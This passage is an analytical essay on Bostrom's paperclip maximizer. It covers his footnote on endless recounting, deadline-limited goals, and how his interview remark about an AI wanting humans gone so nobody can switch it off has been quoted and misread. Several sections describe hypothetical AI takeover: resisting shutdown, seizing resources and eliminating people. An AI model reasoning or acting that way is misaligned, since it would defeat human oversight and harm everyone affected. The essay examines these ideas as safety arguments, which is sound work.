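Bostrom then asked what the AI would do after it finished. He said it could count the clips again, or develop a better counting apparatus, "perhaps one that is the size of the planet or larger". The argument comes from footnote 18 of his 2012 paper, where the goal is to make 32 paperclips. An AI that has made them can't be completely certain that it has, so it can use more resources to check and fix any mistake. If the chance of an error is one in a thousand after the first count, and each further count cuts it a thousandfold, a second count raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.9999%, and a third adds less than one in a million. Stopping doesn't raise the probability at all, so the AI keeps counting and acquiring resources to count with.

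The footnote says this could happen "if there were no relevant cost to the agent". That condition matters because an AI with a second goal would need its resources for that goal too. Even with a single goal, seizing a planet to recount some clips might provoke people into attacking the factory. If the AI had to make exactly 1,000 clips every year, a one-in-a-million risk to next year's clips would outweigh a one-in-a-billion improvement in this year's count.

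A deadline can also remove the reason to go on checking. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or taking people apart for their atoms would only delay the milk. But after the delivery, the AI might still be unsure whether it had brought the milk, and if it hadn't, it could still bring some. A goal of delivering the milk "within ten minutes" is safer than "as soon as possible", because after ten minutes nothing the AI does can change whether it succeeded.

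Miles's proposal already had a time limit. If the goal is to make 1,000 clips within ten days, a count on the eleventh day may find a mistake, but the AI can no longer correct it. Bostrom's planet-sized counter makes sense only if the AI can still make up a shortfall later, or if it thinks its clock may be wrong and time remains. To justify eliminating humanity before the deadline, the AI would need a plan that worked within days and was more likely to meet the goal than simply making the clips.

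## How the remark has been quoted, changed and misread

Wikipedia's article on instrumental convergence quotes all five sentences of Bostrom's answer to Miles under the heading "Paperclip maximizer". An archived copy from 1 February 2022 already includes the quotation. The editors credit it to Bostrom "as quoted in" the Huffington Post interview and give the interview's headline and date.

The quotation may be older than that. The article's current footnote gives 30 November 2018 as the day an editor consulted the interview, which makes late 2018 a plausible date for the addition. But the 2022 copy has no such date, and an editor could have copied the fuller footnote from another article later.

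Know Your Meme, a site that catalogues internet jokes and catchphrases, wrongly attributes the same five sentences from 2014 to Bostrom's 2003 paper. The writer of the entry may have misread Wikipedia, where the quotation directly follows a summary of that paper. The error makes it seem that the off switch comes from the 2003 paper, in which nobody tries to switch the AI off.

Some authors quote Bostrom's written work instead. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 journal article about the gradual transfer of agency to AI, quotes his formal statement of instrumental convergence, which mentions neither paper clips nor an off switch. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of his 2025 book, Tom Ough takes the paperclip factory from *Superintelligence* but quotes the 2003 paper on what happens next. The Economist also quoted the 2003 paper when it told the story in 2016.

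A 2021 journal article, *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, comes closer to the interview. It credits Bostrom with warning that a machine might detect and disable its kill switch. In the interview, the AI would instead prefer that nobody was there to press the switch.

### Retellings in other words

Most writers who retell the story in their own words say that people die because the AI wants their matter or the resources they live on. Less than three weeks after the interview, Chen described a machine that collects paper clips and makes itself smarter to collect more. It then buys clips, steals them and perhaps turns the whole earth into a factory. Her version includes the self-improvement that Miles had asked about and Bostrom had left out.

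Bostrom didn't always mention that humans might switch the AI off. According to The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, he told an audience in Santa Fe about a "bubble of paper clips spreading through the universe" and added that this would be "a low-value future". The game Universal Paperclips, which the designer Frank Lantz released in October 2017, also focuses on converting matter. As Know Your Meme describes it, the player controls the AI and tries to turn everything in the universe into paperclips.

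Later versions give the AI several motives involving resources. In a 2024 Quillette article, the superintelligence decides that people are "a waste of resources". *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of robot behaviour based on science fiction, includes a monologue by a paperclip-making AI that regards humans as a source of atoms. The test then lists possible next actions for the AI, from converting the entire planet to looking for methods that harm nobody.

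In the introduction to his 2026 Wired interview with Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, Steven Levy writes that the AI destroys humanity because "all those resource-needy people are an impediment" to making paper clips. The wording is Levy's, but he presents it as a summary of the 2014 book. Levy's reason, that people consume resources, differs from both reasons Bostrom gave Miles. Nate Soares, by contrast, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that people tend to die "as a side effect" when AIs that don't care about them use the world's resources.

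*Let's make paperclips!*, by the computer scientist Venkat Arun, keeps the off switch from Bostrom's remark. The AI might resist being switched off, but people die because it takes the resources they need. Arun thinks that once people are gone, making as many clips as possible would require mining, space travel and a great deal of science, and that play and art might follow. He also thinks that without a central authority, machines that put more energy into copying themselves and less into clips would take over, until clip-making was only a leftover habit. A paperclip maximizer that foresaw this would have a strong reason to keep control of its machines.

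The interview passage is therefore often quoted, but the story is usually told differently. In these examples, only the exact quotations include the risk of shutdown as the AI's reason for wanting no humans. Some explainers now leave out paper clips altogether. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from September 2026, mentions neither them nor Bostrom, but it lists resisting shutdown among the things a rogue AI might do, along with developing weapons and attacking infrastructure.

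### "Within a century"

The Huffington Post reported in its headline that, according to an Oxford professor, AI "may doom the human race within a century." Bostrom makes no such forecast in the answers that Miles printed. He came closest when he discussed making people smarter. "Presuming superintelligence doesn't happen until the second half of the century," he said, there might be time to raise a group of cognitively enhanced humans who could work on controlling it. An editor could have got "within a century" from this, since 2100 is less than a century after 2014. But Bostrom was supposing a late date for the sake of argument, and he was discussing when superintelligence might arrive, not when it might kill everyone.

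The BBC and the magazine Dazed repeated the figure in 2014 as Bostrom's view. In her Dazed article *Stephen Hawking*, Tsjeng (2014) reported that "Professor Nick Bostrum" believed superintelligent AI "could spell doom for mankind within a century". The misspelling suggests she wasn't working from his book.

Another possible source is *Oxford professor thinks artificial intelligence will destroy us all* (Matthews, 2014), an interview that Vox published on 19 August 2014, three days before the Huffington Post interview. Its opening mentions Bostrom's writing on how likely it is that all intelligent life on earth will become extinct, from any cause, "in the next century". Tsjeng's wording is closer to the Huffington Post headline, which has both "doom" and "within a century".

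In The Irish Times interview *Is artificial intelligence the greatest threat to humankind?*, the interviewer asked how long people had before a machine became superintelligent. Bostrom replied, "Nobody knows." He cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer gave a 50% probability of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. He added that it could come much sooner or later, and that people should think of a spread of possible dates instead of one year. The survey was about human-level AI, which would have to improve further to become superintelligent.

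Other headlines made Bostrom sound more certain than he was. Vox wrote in a headline that AI "will destroy us all", but he told Miles that controlling a superintelligence was extremely difficult but "not impossible". After his 2015 TED talk, IBTimes UK wrote in the headline of *AI expert Nick Bostrom* that machine superintelligence "will have no off switch", though he had said in the talk that shutting a system down is "not necessarily so easy" once people depend on it. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's 2015 profile of Bostrom, both sides of the debate appeared "in caricature" because people were arguing on blogs and in the popular press, with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it.

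### Hatred and fear

An AI that wants people gone because they might switch it off can sound frightened or hostile. Tsjeng mentioned *Terminator* and ended her article with a joke about stockpiling weapons for the coming war. Even articles that reject this reading may be illustrated with it. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) says that an AI "doesn't have to be evil", above a picture of a robot army with a caption about "robot overlords".

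Yudkowsky wrote the best-known correction, which Soares quotes in *But why would the AI kill us?*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". In the rest of the sentence, he adds that people are made of atoms which the AI can use for something else. The line now competes with Bostrom's answer as a short version of the argument. It omits the off switch, the part of Bostrom's answer that most easily suggests fear.

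Bostrom also described an extinction in which the AI doesn't single people out. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, humanity dies because the AI covers the earth's surface, perhaps within days or weeks, with solar panels, nuclear reactors, computing centres and rocket launchers. The AI might also take human brains apart and scan them if they held useful information.

### A prediction about paper clips

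Some people know the story as a forecast that AI will produce endless paperclips. *Back to Square One* (2021), a joke paper about a superhuman player of Chutes and Ladders, parodies this misreading. Citing "a half-remembered advertisement" for Bostrom's book, it claims that every superhuman machine will eventually generate a limitless supply of paperclips, and presents this as a remedy for a shortage of office supplies.

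After its long quotation, the Wikipedia article explains that Bostrom doesn't believe the paperclip scenario itself will happen. He uses it to illustrate the danger of building a superintelligence without knowing how to make it safe. The LessWrong entry on the thought experiment adds that paperclips were a suitable example because nobody was likely to build an AI to make them and because people have little emotional attachment to them. If the AI's goal were to cure cancer or win a war, readers might argue about whether the goal justified the harm.

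This correction can go too far, because Bostrom took the wider danger seriously. According to Miles, Bostrom thought in 2014 that a catastrophic outcome was more likely than a good one as things stood. He has since put more emphasis on the benefits. In a recent paper discussed in Levy's interview, he suggests that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth taking, because advanced AI might free people from their "universal death sentence". Futurism's *Matrix Math* quotes him calling himself "a fretful optimist" in the same interview.

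### A badly worded order

In another common reading, the AI destroys the world by following a careless instruction exactly. The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways than turning us into* describes an AI that "interprets its task literally", while Chen blames "bad programming". Bostrom somewhat encouraged this view. When Miles suggested making human happiness the goal, he replied that the AI might attach electrodes to every human brain and stimulate the pleasure centres. He said it was hard to specify what we want in English, "let alone in computer code".

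A superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be better than people at working out what its designers had meant, and it could know that they wanted only a modest supply of clips. It would carry on because its goal is to have as many clips as possible, and that goal doesn't include the designers' wishes. In the abstract of his 2003 paper, Bostrom makes the designers responsible for the AI's "original motivations". In an article on the Oxford Martin School website, he warns of "a failure to install the right kind of goals". Both phrases are about what the AI wants, not about it misunderstanding anyone. Clearer instructions would help only if the AI already wanted to do what people meant.

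In Yudkowsky's later account, the AI ends up with a goal that nobody chose, which is even further from the story of a badly worded order. If developers trained an AI to cure diseases, for example, it might come to value some odd pattern that happened to accompany success during training, and rewording the request wouldn't remove that pattern. The editors of LessWrong have renamed their entry on the paperclip maximizer "Squiggle Maximizer", which makes it harder to imagine that someone ordered the product.

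Yudkowsky's brief message of March 2003 fits this account but doesn't confirm that he meant it from the start. The LessWrong entry also still includes an older lesson, that a dependably safe AI would need its programmers to give it human values explicitly, or the goal and ability to infer them. That would help the designers in Bostrom's 2003 example, who chose the wrong goal. The designers in Yudkowsky's case would also need a way to make sure the AI had adopted the goal they chose.

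### Corporations

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks stories like Bostrom's are really about companies. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay BuzzFeed News published in December 2017, he discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists picture unrestrained capitalism when they try to imagine a superintelligence, and that they find such a machine believable because they know businesses that grow as fast as they can whatever the harm to others.

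This may well explain why the idea is popular in Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The comparison could even support Bostrom, because if organizations made up of people and subject to laws still ignore the harm they do, a machine with a single goal would have less to restrain it. The likeness is also limited. Corporations do much worse than individual people in many fields, as Bostrom pointed out in 2003. A corporation also needs living workers and customers, and a court can dissolve it, while a paperclip maximizer that had outgrown human control would face neither constraint.

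Erik J. Larson argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) that thought experiments like this one reveal more about our intuitions and fears than about AI. One of his examples is Leibniz's mill, a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor can walk around inside it. The visitor finds only parts pushing on other parts, and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz relied on readers to share his sense that something was missing. Bostrom's argument relies less on intuition, since anyone who grants the AI's goal and abilities can work out which actions would lead to more clips. Larson's doubt applies more strongly to the assumption that an AI would have such a goal.
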